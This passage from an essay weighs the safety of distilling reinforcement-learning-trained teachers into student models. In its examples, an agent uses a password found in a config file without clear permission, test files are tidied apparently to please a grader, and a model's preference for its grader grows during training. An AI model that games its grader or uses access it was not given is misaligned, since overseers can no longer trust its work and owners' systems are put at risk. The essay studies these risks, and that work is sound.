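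Agents' traces are also hard to judge and to edit. Deleting a folder may be routine tidying or serious damage, depending on what the folder held. Suppose a teacher searches a configuration file for a password and later uses it to log in to a server. If the developer deletes the search but leaves the login, the student learns to use a password without learning where it came from or whether the student had permission to use it. Removing the whole trace is safer, but removing every trace with a questionable step could leave few examples of the hardest tasks.

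Inspecting the traces reveals even less when the student is trained only on the teacher's actions, because the developer can see what the teacher did but not why. For example, a trace in which the teacher tidies up test files looks the same whether the teacher was following the user's wishes or anticipating a grader. The student will also generate its own reasoning once its thinking phase is turned back on.

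On-policy distillation loses most of this advantage because there is no finished dataset to read in advance. DeepSeek-V4's students matched their teachers' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because scores for single sampled tokens were noisy and often made training unstable. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable only when the teachers came from the same starting model as the student. Both choices help keep training stable, but they also let hidden traits pass most easily from teacher to student. On-policy distillation therefore has the weakest safety case, even though the developers who combine distillation and reinforcement learning most successfully use it.

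### Stopping at a chosen point

A developer can also choose how much outcome-based training to copy. In the OpenAI run that Højmark and colleagues studied, the model's preference for its grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. A developer who noticed such a change could take traces from an earlier checkpoint and accept some loss of ability. The student would then stay at that checkpoint's level, because its own training would not reward it for finding new tricks.

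A developer can also stop reinforcement learning early and release the earlier checkpoint. Distillation lets the developer start again from a different base model, which mostly avoids carrying over whatever the teacher's weights contain beyond its visible behaviour. The developer can also train many models on one carefully checked set of traces without repeating the search that produced them.

Choosing the right point to stop requires a test that detects the problem in time, and an unwanted trait may appear along with the ability the developer wants. The developer also has to avoid resuming reinforcement learning later, because another round can amplify a habit that was too rare to notice in the student. Most of the developers discussed here continued to use reinforcement learning somewhere because it made their models better.

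Traces can also spread the effects of reinforcement learning further than a developer intends. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how current models shape future ones, observes that companies keep answers and reasoning from successful reinforcement learning runs and mix them into the training data of later models. A base model may therefore have learned from such traces before its developer decides whether to distill. Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be easy to correct with new training data, but thinks broad attitudes and goals could be much harder to change.

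For a developer who wants traces that people can read, this safety case is strongest when SFT trains a separate base model on a reward-trained teacher's traces, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student scored 4.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified with SFT than with on-policy distillation, even though teacher and student shared a base model. The gap may well be larger for tasks that take longer than fixing a single bug.
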